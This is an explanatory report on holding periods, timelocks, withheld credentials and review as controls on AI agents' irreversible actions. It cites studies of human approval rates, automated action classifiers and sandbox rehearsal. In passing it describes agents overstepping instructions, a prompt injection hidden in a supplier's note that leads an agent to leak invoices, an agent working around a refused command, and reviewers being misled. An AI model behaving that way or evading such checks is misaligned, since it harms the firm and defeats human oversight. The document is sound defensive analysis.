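| True chance of harm | Best wait | Cost at best wait | Cost at 9.2 hours | Cost with no wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 hours | £10,320 | £10,580 | £50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 hours | £1,220 | £1,220 | £5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 hours | £230 | £290 | £500 |
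| 1 in 100,000 | None | £50 | £190 | £50 |

A tenfold error in p changes the best wait by only 4.6 hours, because the formula uses the logarithm of p. Sticking to 9.2 hours adds less than 3 per cent to the cost if the true chance is ten times higher than the shop thought, and about a quarter if it is ten times lower. If it is a hundred times lower, the shop should not have made the action wait at all. Errors of the same size in H have the same effect, because the formula uses only the product of p and H.

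An error in r matters much more. If review is ten times slower than the shop thought, the best wait is 46 hours, which would cost about £2,320 on average. Releasing the action after 9.2 hours would cost about £3,710. If review is ten times faster, the best wait is less than an hour and a half. A firm with limited time for research should therefore time its reviewers before refining its estimate of p.

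Waiting can be pointless if mistakes are discovered extremely slowly. Anthropic took more than two months to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and if discovery takes anywhere near that long, few firms could wait long enough for the delay to be useful.

### Whose costs to count

The formula gives the best wait for whoever bears the costs in it. For example, before the reimbursement rule, British banks repaid fraud victims 54 per cent of their losses, according to Frontier Economics, so for a bank H was not much more than half the real loss. The bank that received the stolen money usually repaid nothing. The rule made that bank responsible for half of each reimbursement, and banks told Frontier Economics that this gave them a reason to invest in stopping fraud.

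Waiting can leave others worse off too. A British bank that holds a payment has to cover interest and late charges, but the FCA says the bank doesn't have to compensate a customer who misses an investment opportunity. A bank that counts only its own costs may therefore hold payments too long. The shop should include its customers' losses in H and the inconvenience of a late refund in c, even if it won't have to pay for either.

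### What the model leaves out

A formula based on averages is a poor guide to catastrophic harm. It treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing £5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of £5,000. A large bank making thousands of such decisions might reasonably do the same, but the first £5 million loss would bankrupt a firm worth £3 million.

Raising H doesn't solve this. If the possible harm is £5 billion instead of £5 million, the best wait rises only to 23 hours. Review still can't catch a fifth of harmful actions, so the expected loss from each action is about £1 million even after the wait. An agent shouldn't take an action with that much at stake just because 23 hours have passed, and in most firms it shouldn't have the power to take it at all.

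The model also needs a value for p, which may be unknown for a new agent. If the agent has taken 1,000 actions of some type without causing harm, the true chance of harm could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. Its record also provides little evidence about the chance of harm in new kinds of work.

Even a good average can mislead, because actions of the same type may carry very different risks. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the shop's ordinary payments to its packaging supplier is fraudulent, that each fraud costs £80,000, and that an hour's wait costs £1. Suppose also that staff can catch 90 per cent of frauds, at a rate of one per hour. Waiting then saves only 72p an hour at first, less than it costs, so ordinary payments should go out at once. If the supplier has just emailed new bank details, the chance of fraud might be one in 20, and the best wait is then just over eight hours.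 No single wait suits both kinds of payment, which supports the British decision to let banks hold only suspicious ones.

Finally, each hour of waiting may cost more than the last. If waiting in the worked example costs £20 an hour at first and that rate rises by £20 every hour, the best wait falls from 9.2 hours to about 5.5. During a cyberattack, the cost may rise so steeply that the best wait is a few minutes or none.

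Other harms from delay come all at once, as when a supplier stops deliveries because a payment is late. In that case the shop should work back from the payment deadline, leaving enough time after the review to make the payment and fix any problems with it.

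## Building the delay so that it holds

The online shop now knows roughly how long it wants to hold a payment to new bank details. Something outside the agent has to enforce that wait, because the agent may not follow an instruction to wait. A timer can store the complete action and block it from running before a set time. Or the shop can withhold something the action needs, such as a bank credential, until a later step.

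### How a timelock works

Some of the best-documented timers are the timelocks that protect programs on blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, and programs on it can hold large sums of money. Users often govern such a program through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote on changes. The members may vote for a bad change, or a few may buy enough votes to push one through. A timelock delays the change after the vote so that the others can object or withdraw their money.

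In the ready-made code for the Stellar blockchain that OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* documents, an action goes through these steps:

1. A proposer schedules the action, giving the program to call, the command and every detail of it, such as the amount and the recipient. The timelock turns all this into a fingerprint, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single detail.
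2. The timer starts. The proposer can choose a longer wait than the minimum but not a shorter one.
3. While the action waits, a canceller can remove it. The proposer may schedule it again, but the timer then starts from zero.
4. When the time is up, the action becomes ready, and an executor can run it.

Freezing the details matters because people might otherwise review one action and run another. If the queue held only the words "pay the packaging supplier", someone could change the account number after the review. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* describes a version for another blockchain, Sui, with an extra protection. This timelock stores the details when the proposer schedules the action and supplies them itself at execution, so the executor cannot enter different ones. Paying a different account would require scheduling a new action and waiting again.

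The timelock also has to be the only way to issue privileged commands. OpenZeppelin recommends making it the owner of the program it protects, so that the program accepts those commands from nowhere else. Maple Finance's *Governor Timelock* describes how a timelock at a blockchain lending business replaced a single account that could change the system's settings immediately. If the old account had kept its powers, anyone controlling it could have bypassed the delay.

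### Who gets how long to object

*TimeLock Delay* (2025), a guide for DAOs, recommends much longer waits than *Temporal Patterns*, a collection of designs for controlling AI agents:

| Level of risk | DAO decisions, in *TimeLock Delay* | AI agents' actions, in *Temporal Patterns* |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 to 48 hours | 15 minutes |
| Medium | 2 to 7 days | 1 hour |
| High | 7 to 14 days | 4 hours |
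| Critical | 14 to 30 days | 24 hours |

Neither guide supports these suggestions with measurements. The gap is most likely due to who has to react. A DAO's members are strangers scattered around the world who need time to hear of a change, argue about it and perhaps withdraw their money, while the shop needs a reply from two or three employees.

Blockchain designers also differ over who can stop an action. Aragon's *Reasons for the delay period in the transaction* describes an older system in which members of the community can challenge any scheduled action. In OpenZeppelin's Stellar version, everyone who is given the power to propose at the start can also cancel. According to Maple Finance's *GovernorTimelock*, the canceller can stop proposals but can't stop changes to who holds which role, presumably so that a dishonest canceller can't block its own removal.

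The shop's agent should only be able to propose actions. Several employees should be able to cancel them, since a mistaken cancellation usually only makes a payment late. If the agent could cancel too, it might cancel a change meant to reduce its permissions.

### Withholding something the action needs

An untargeted missile is complete except for its coordinates. The shop could similarly let the agent prepare every part of a payment except one. The obvious part to withhold is the credential, a secret key that proves to the bank that an instruction comes from the shop. If a separate payment service keeps the key, the agent can fill in a payment but can't send it.

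The shop could also withhold the recipient's account number from the agent. The agent would ask to pay "supplier 17", and the payment service would look up the account in a list that the agent can't edit. This is the closest parallel to de-targeting, and it also resembles the British launch message, which identifies targets by label. It would be particularly useful against invoice fraud, because an agent that believed a fraudster's email still couldn't put the fraudster's account number into a payment.

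Trident also shows that this design can produce very little delay. The coordinates are already on the submarine, so keeping them out of the missiles barely slows a crew that intends to fire.

In the same way, a bank key in a file on the agent's own machine is only nominally out of reach. Keeping it there might prevent a mistake, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task may find it. The shop should store the key on a system where the agent has no account.

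The access granted after a delay also needs limits. If the payment service handed over a permanent key after the first wait, the agent could make every later payment without waiting. The service should use the key itself, or issue one that works for a single payment and expires within minutes. *Temporal Patterns* recommends time limits for all of an agent's permissions, such as one hour for emergency access, four hours for customer data and a week for changing a live database. A program would check every minute for expired permissions and remove them from every connected system. These limits suit continuing work better than single actions, because a week is far too long for one reviewed command.

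The timer and the withheld key each cover a gap in the other. A timer preserves the exact action that people reviewed, but it is useless if the agent can reach the bank another way. A withheld key blocks those other routes, but it would also work for a payment that someone had altered after the review. The shop can combine the two by keeping the key inside the service that runs the timer. A blockchain timelock already does this in effect, because it withholds ownership of the program.

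### If nobody responds

If nobody has cancelled or confirmed an action by the end of the wait, the software can either run it or let it lapse. *Temporal Patterns* requires a final confirmation before anything runs. OpenZeppelin's timelocks allow an action to run if nobody has cancelled it. Somebody has to trigger the execution, but that person doesn't have to review anything, and a DAO can allow anyone to trigger it.

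The better default depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that an unread action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, and L the cost of letting a harmless action lapse. Running an unread action costs pH on average. Letting it lapse costs (1 − p)L, because a lapse does damage only when the action was harmless. The action should lapse if

pH > (1 − p)L

How often actions go unread makes no difference to which default is better. It affects only how much the choice matters.

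Suppose that letting a genuine payment lapse costs the shop £200 in late fees and staff time. In the earlier invented figures, one in 20 payments to new bank details is fraudulent, and each fraud costs £80,000. Running such a payment unread therefore costs £4,000 on average, while letting it lapse costs £190, so it should lapse. For an ordinary payment, with a fraud rate of one in 100,000, running it unread costs 80p on average and letting it lapse costs almost £200, so it should run.

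The shop should estimate p separately for unread actions. It may be higher than for actions in general, since a fraudster could choose a bank holiday, when nobody is looking. Letting an unread action lapse is also the wrong default for some protective actions. If a security agent asks to disconnect a server during a real attack, L could be the value of the business.

An action should not stay ready to run forever. If someone approved a payment in March and it ran in November, it would rest on facts nobody had checked for eight months. According to *TimeLock Delay*, actions in OpenZeppelin's original TimelockController never expire, so a DAO has to keep reviewing its old proposals and cancelling the outdated ones. The Sui version gives every action a grace period of at most 60 days after the wait. Once that period ends, people can cancel the action but can't run it. For the shop's payments,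 a grace period of two working days would be more sensible.

### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

An agent that could shorten the delay could avoid it. OpenZeppelin deals with this by sending changes to the delay through the timelock itself. If the minimum is two days, reducing it to one hour takes two days, during which the cancellers can see the request and stop it. In the Sui version, actions already in the queue keep their original scheduled times, so a later change to the delay can't make them run sooner.

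The system is most vulnerable during setup. In the Stellar version, OpenZeppelin allows an outside administrator to assign roles without waiting, and recommends that the administrator give up this power once the roles are in place. A firm can easily neglect this step, because an account that can fix anything immediately is convenient.

*Temporal Patterns* describes a related safeguard, a switch that suspends an agent if people stop checking in. It recommends running the switch on a different cloud account and network, with separate logins, and giving the agent no access to the switch's code or settings. The same advice suits a holding period, and should cover the notices as well as the timer, because a delay is of little use if the people who could cancel the action never hear about it.

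*Temporal Patterns* also addresses the risk that an agent, or a person using it, disguises one large action as several small ones. If a requester's recent actions would together exceed the high-impact threshold, those actions get the longer wait appropriate to their combined effect.

### Checking the facts again when the wait ends

Freezing an action prevents people from altering it, but circumstances can still change during the wait. A timelock can confirm that the action is unchanged and that enough time has passed, and it can require an earlier action to have run first. But if the delayed action is paying an invoice, the timelock can't detect that a colleague has paid it by card in the meantime.

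The shop should therefore store a few conditions with each action, and its software should test them immediately before execution. If one fails, the software should stop the action rather than adjust it to fit the new facts, because nobody has reviewed the adjusted version.

Before it deletes old customer records, the shop also has to decide what to freeze. If it freezes the rule, "customers who have bought nothing for five years", the list on the day of deletion may include names that the billing colleague never saw. If it freezes the list of 40,000 names, some of those customers may have placed an order since. The best solution is to freeze the list, check every name against the rule again at the end, and drop anyone who no longer qualifies. The software should never add a name, but it can drop names because that only makes the action smaller than the one people approved.

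The final test and the execution have to happen together, or the facts could change between them. OpenZeppelin's Sui code does this with a ticket. When an executor triggers an action, the timelock issues the ticket, and another part of the program must use it within the same transaction, so nobody can save the permission for later. If nothing uses the ticket, the whole transaction fails, as if the executor had never triggered the action.

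### One supplier payment from start to finish

The packaging supplier has sent an invoice for £80,000, due in three weeks, and an email with new bank details. The shop's staff work from nine to five. The shop holds such payments for nine working hours, slightly longer than the best wait the earlier formula gave.

1. On Monday at 10 a.m. the agent submits two linked requests, to change the supplier's account number and to pay the invoice. It has no bank key and can't edit the supplier list. The second request can't run until the first is complete.
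2. At 11 a.m. the finance manager approves both. The payment service records the invoice number, the amount, the supplier and the new account number, and starts the timer.
3. The service sends the full details to an accounts clerk and to the buyer who deals with the supplier. Each of them can cancel.
4. At 2 p.m. the clerk telephones the supplier on the number the shop already had. The supplier confirms the change, and the clerk records the call and completes the first request.
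5. On Tuesday at noon the wait ends. The payment becomes ready, but no money moves.
6. At 2 p.m. the buyer, who knows that the boxes have arrived, gives the final confirmation.
7. The payment service checks that the invoice is still unpaid, that the amount still matches it, that the account number is the one the clerk confirmed, and that nobody has withdrawn an approval.
8. The service uses the key to send the payment, then marks the request as done so that it can't run twice.

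If the supplier had told the clerk that it had not changed banks, she would have cancelled both requests on Monday afternoon. If nobody had given the final confirmation by noon on Thursday, the payment would have lapsed. The shop could have started again with a new wait and still paid on time.

The procedure takes three people's time, which is reasonable for an £80,000 payment to an unfamiliar account but excessive for £40 of parcel tape from a supplier the shop has paid every month for years.

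### Releasing an action early

Some waits will turn out to be too long. If the packaging supplier will not load its lorry on Monday unless the money arrives by five o'clock, the shop needs a way to pay before Tuesday. It should set the rules for early payment in advance, because people under pressure are bad at making them up.

The two guides suggest different limits on shortening a delay. *Temporal Patterns* requires higher authority to shorten a wait than to make the original request, and at least five minutes must remain. That is enough time for someone already watching the queue to object, but hardly enough to reach a supplier by telephone. *TimeLock Delay* would allow faster execution only for critical security fixes, and suggests requiring both a large majority of votes and the agreement of a small group that holds the emergency keys.

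A workable rule for the shop might look like this:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who can shorten the wait? | The finance director, or a named deputy |
| Who must also agree? | A second person who neither requested nor approved the payment |
| Which actions qualify? | Those where waiting would cause a specific loss before the wait ends |
| Which never qualify? | Changes to the timer, the supplier list or anyone's permissions |
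| What remains compulsory? | The call to the supplier and the final check of the facts |
| What goes in the record? | The names, the times, the reason and how much of the wait was left |

The fifth rule is the most important. The director can cut the spare hours from the wait, but the shop must still check whether the bank details are real. If it can't reach the supplier by five o'clock, the director should accept a late delivery rather than risk £80,000.

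A claim of urgency is a reason for suspicion, since fraudsters use time pressure to stop people from checking. An agent that reads a fraudulent email may pass the false deadline on to the manager. *Temporal Patterns* recommends flagging any requester who calls more than half of their requests urgent. The shop should also track how often its staff release held payments early. If they release a third of them early, either the wait is too long or they no longer take it seriously.

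The British Prime Minister, by contrast, can act alone and in secret to shorten the submarine's notice to fire. Requiring a second approver could block the change if that person were killed in an attack, and a visible change in readiness could make a crisis worse. A firm that pays suppliers has neither problem, so it has no good reason to let one person shorten a delay alone and in secret. But it can follow the British arrangement by giving the power to shorten the delay to someone who must answer for the decision.

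### Whether the delay helps attackers

The main objection to timelocks is that they slow down defenders. *TimeLock Delay* accepts that too long a wait can "hinder responsiveness to urgent issues". Suppose a thief finds a flaw in a program that holds a DAO's money. The repair is a change to the program, so it has to wait, perhaps for a week. The delay meant to protect the members would then give the thief time to steal their money, and on a public blockchain the thief could also read the proposed repair.

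In response, the guide proposes emergency powers. A small council could speed up a security fix or pause the queue, and members could veto a proposal in it. Pausing the queue works well against a harmful proposal waiting in it, but doesn't stop a thief who is taking money without using the queue. For that, the program needs a separate switch that stops withdrawals, and someone who can use it immediately.

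A better general reply is that designers can exempt from the delay steps that only reduce what people or programs can do, such as suspending payments or disconnecting a server. Staff could then use the emergency procedure for the repair. The defenders would lose little time, and an attacker who took control of the agent could use the exemption only to switch things off.

That power can still do harm. While a DAO's program is paused, honest members can't withdraw their money either, and whoever controls the pause might use it to pressure them. A pause should therefore end automatically after a few days unless a larger group renews it.

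The objection is strong against a single fixed delay for every action, but much weaker if some actions are exempt. It still has some force when only an irreversible action would stop an attack. Two people then have to decide quickly, and finding the second will take minutes that a firm without a delay wouldn't lose. For most firms the delay is still worthwhile, because such emergencies are far rarer than fraudulent invoices.

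### How outsiders could check the delay

Anyone can check whether a timelock on a public blockchain was obeyed. OpenZeppelin's Sui code publishes a notice each time somebody schedules, cancels or executes an action, and each time the minimum delay changes. An outsider can subtract the scheduling time from the execution time to see whether each action waited as long as required.

A firm's queue is private, so an auditor has to check that each wait was observed. The firm's log should show when each person approved an action, when the wait ended, when the action ran and whether anyone shortened the wait. A program can compare these times for every payment, so the auditor needn't rely on a sample. The payment service could also send the auditor a fingerprint of each log entry as soon as it creates the entry, which would make it harder for the firm to rewrite the log unnoticed.

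But the log contains only the payments that went through the timer. The auditor should therefore also check each payment on the bank statement against the log, which may reveal more than any inspection of the timer. If a payment is missing from the log, the shop has another way to pay that the delay doesn't cover.

The auditor can use drills to check what the records don't show. With the firm's agreement, it could submit a £1 payment to its own account and see whether the payment is held and whether the notices reach the right people. Somebody could cancel that payment, and the staff could leave a second one alone to see if it lapses. At least one drill should take place on a Friday evening, and at least one should use the emergency procedure. These drills can show that the system works, but not whether reviewers would notice a bad payment among many good ones, which is harder to test.

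None of this is possible with Trident. No outsider can set a crew an exercise, and a published log of the submarine's readiness would show an enemy when the crew was least able to respond.

### What the law and the American accord require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include some software for choosing between job applicants and some AI safety components in medical devices. An agent that only pays a shop's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

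The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

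The article sets no waiting period. Its nearest equivalent is a rule about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. An organisation that uses one can't act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but they could do that in a minute. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider two checks disproportionate.

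A holding period could still help a firm comply. A deletion can finish in a few thousandths of a second, before anyone could press a stop button, but holding it in a queue first gives people time to stop it. The article leaves the choice of method open, though, and a firm might reasonably have a person approve each action instead.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, if such a system is intended for public authorities, its providers and users must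 comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

The same dates apply to the duty to keep records. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The article doesn't require a firm to delay its system's actions, but if the firm did, such a log could help an auditor check the delay.

The American commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

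1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

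In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. They are to announce by the same day how they will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

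None of these rules or reported commitments requires an AI system to wait before it acts. A company could put a holding period into its own minimum standards, which would give its auditor a written rule to test. The shop could write the wait into its contract with the agent's supplier.

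## Checking the action while it waits

The online shop could hold an £80,000 payment for nine hours, prove to its auditor that it had done so, and still pay a fraudster because nobody phoned the supplier. A delay without a check prevents only the mistakes that come to light on their own, for instance if the real supplier happens to ring about something else. Researchers have begun to measure the share of harmful actions that review catches (q in the earlier cost formula), and human reviewers catch a smaller share than a designer might hope.

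### What a reviewer has to see

A reviewer needs to see the exact action, the reason for it and its likely effects, and needs a way to cancel it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong when the reviewer sees only the action. A user tells an agent to send the company's auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks wrong only to someone who knows both the original instruction and what went into the file.

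Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups and had each person judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each group saw a different screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
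| Also the original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts may also have helped, but the difference between the last two screens, after statistical adjustment, was about 8 percentage points, with a plausible range from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

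A long log is a poor aid on its own. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which people missed small but important errors when they read a wordy list of an agent's steps. A bare command can be just as unhelpful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 31 of them to uninformative approval requests. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains.

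The screen should show the manager's original request, word for word, as the reason for the action, because the agent's own explanation comes from the model that may have made the mistake. The screen should also show whether anyone could undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends.

Cancelling one command may not be enough. An interviewee in that study refused several of the agent's requests. The agent then continued by another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. So when the billing colleague cancels a deletion, the shop should also hold any new command that would have a similar effect, and tell the agent why she cancelled it so that it can propose something safer.

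### Whether extra time improves judgement

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, ran an early test of whether more time helps people resist bad advice from an AI. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, but had reversed a correct prediction in 8 of the 36 cases. Participants had between 10 and 25 seconds for each case and couldn't move on early. They rejected 48 per cent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25.

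A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. One group had 25 seconds for cases in which the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest. When the AI was wrong in a low-confidence case, this group answered correctly 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 36.4 per cent for a group that had 17.5 seconds for every case. A third group had the same timing as the first but also saw that the AI's confidence was low, and it got 43.8 per cent of those cases right. Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 per cent in every group, including one that worked without the AI.

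Extra time therefore did very little until people knew why they had it. Rastogi and colleagues didn't test the warning without the extra time, so the warning may account for most of the effect. The shop's queue should at least show why it is holding a payment ("new bank details, received by email") instead of just marking it as pending.

Later experiments also had mixed results. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), researchers made people wait 10 seconds before answering whenever they reported very high trust in the AI. The pause improved their accuracy and reduced misplaced reliance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three measures designed to make them think more carefully did not reduce the AI's influence.

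Hurrying people seems to do some harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which 28 participants' average reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found only a marginal increase in overreliance. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure lowered accuracy. The threat of losing money also lowered it, even though people facing that threat spent 40 per cent longer on their first decision.

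All of these experiments involved waits of seconds, while a holding period lasts hours. Their participants could only think longer about the same facts, whereas the shop's clerk can telephone the supplier and learn something new. The experiments therefore probably understate how much a long wait can help if somebody uses it to investigate. They are a fair guide to what happens if the clerk just looks at the screen again. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study what people do at work.

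Reviewers who actively check the work can also miss problems. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected their coding agents' output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects in some tasks than in others. The shop should therefore ask its reviewers to carry out a particular check, such as the telephone call, because "Please review this payment" doesn't tell them what to check.

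### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article gave 93 per cent. These rates prove little by themselves, since most requests are harmless and deserve approval.

In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The decline suggests that approval becomes a habit, but most testers did not refuse the command even early in a session.

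The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check.

Yan (2026), who had no such product to promote, found a milder version of the same problem in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action spent roughly eight seconds on each decision and allowed 40 per cent of those seven. Nearly everyone let the agent ring the airport to confirm a flight, which was harmless. Without that call, the figure is about 32 per cent.

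Another of Yan's groups set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. A firm that lets its staff choose their own rules may therefore get a long queue of requests that staff mostly approve.

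Some people turn off approval requests altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. This could reflect well-founded trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may instead come from fatigue or pressure to keep moving. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had switched approvals off.

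Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of whole plans, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger, but people are evidently reading the plans. A holding queue should therefore look more like a plan, with a few entries that each describe a result someone would care about.

### What automated reviewers miss

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow most actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and an AI model then reasons about these more carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary ones.

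The 17 per cent miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. The 0.4 per cent figure is much more reliable for work inside Anthropic, but it may not hold for a shop's agent, which does different work.

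In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a general request to tidy up as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Asking the user would fix this, but giving the classifier more time wouldn't.

Anthropic doesn't show the classifier the agent's own messages, because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision. When Anthropic included those messages and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on the overstepping actions.

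In the newer test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. These commands were blatant, while the 52 actions in the earlier test mostly looked like ordinary helpfulness, so the result doesn't show that the classifier had improved. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

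OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its own coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of invented cases of overstepping and approved 99.1 per cent of real requests. The paper also says that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee.

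BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a harder test, built on deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which auto mode did much worse and missed 81 per cent of the actions that went too far. Some of those never reached the classifier, because auto mode doesn't check every kind of action, but the classifier still missed 70 per cent of the ones that did reach it. A firm should therefore test a reviewer on unclear requests from its own staff before relying on a published rate.

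A holding period allows a more sensitive filter setting than Anthropic chose. The fast filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of the overstepping actions, but it also flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones, which would be very frustrating if each flag stopped the agent's work. If a flag only sends an irreversible action to a queue for a few hours, the shop can tolerate many more false alarms.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its testers caught very little, but they were clicking through requests in the middle of other work. A clerk whose task is to ring one supplier about one payment is much better placed to catch a problem.

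### Rehearsing on a copy

A firm can often test a command on a copy of its database before running it on the real one, but the British navy has no comparable way to test a strike.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called CAPER that does this for coding agents. Their example is a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only leftovers, and in another it deletes the program's source code, because each project has its own file defining what the command does. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell the two apart. CAPER handles each command as follows:

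1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which is closed off from the network.
2. It runs the command there and records what happens, without yet showing the agent the result.
3. It cuts the record down to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any passwords or keys that the command read.
4. A separate AI model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay. If it refuses, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

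Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on 102 tasks in which a tool looked harmless but deleted or overwrote a file. Each task was paired with another that used the same command and a tool that really was harmless. With auto mode, 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8 per cent with CAPER. Both used the same OpenAI model as reviewer, so auto mode's score may not match that of Anthropic's own version. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8 per cent with auto mode and 6.7 per cent with CAPER.

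They also had the reviewer predict each command's effects by reading the files involved, without running anything. Harm was slightly lower, at 3.9 per cent, but the reviewer blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0 per cent when it had the observed effects. A rehearsal lets the reviewer approve harmless commands with some confidence, while a reviewer that has to guess can be safe only by refusing a great deal. The review took about three seconds, so a rehearsal of this kind doesn't need a long wait.

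The shop could use prediction and rehearsal together. Before the deletion, the agent would have to write down a prediction, such as "removes 40,000 customers and affects no current payments". The shop's software would then delete the records from a copy of the database and run the next day's billing on that copy. Several thousand subscription payments would fail, and the software could flag the conflict with the prediction without anyone reading 40,000 names. This works only if someone thought to test the billing. If the agent chose the tests, it might leave out subscriptions for the same reason it missed them before.

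Rehearsal is least useful for actions that reach outsiders. A copy can show that an email would go to 40,000 people, but not that it would anger half of them. CAPER can record an attempt to send data out but can't undo the sending, so Wu and colleagues disconnect the network first.

A program can also behave differently when it runs again. Malicious software may detect that it is in a closed environment and do nothing until it gets out, and neither set of test tasks included an attacker who did this. CAPER partly avoids the problem by running an approved command only once and keeping the result. The shop can't do that after a day's wait, because the real database will have changed. Before making the live deletion final, the shop should compare it with the rehearsal and cancel it if the number of records deleted differs by more than a few.

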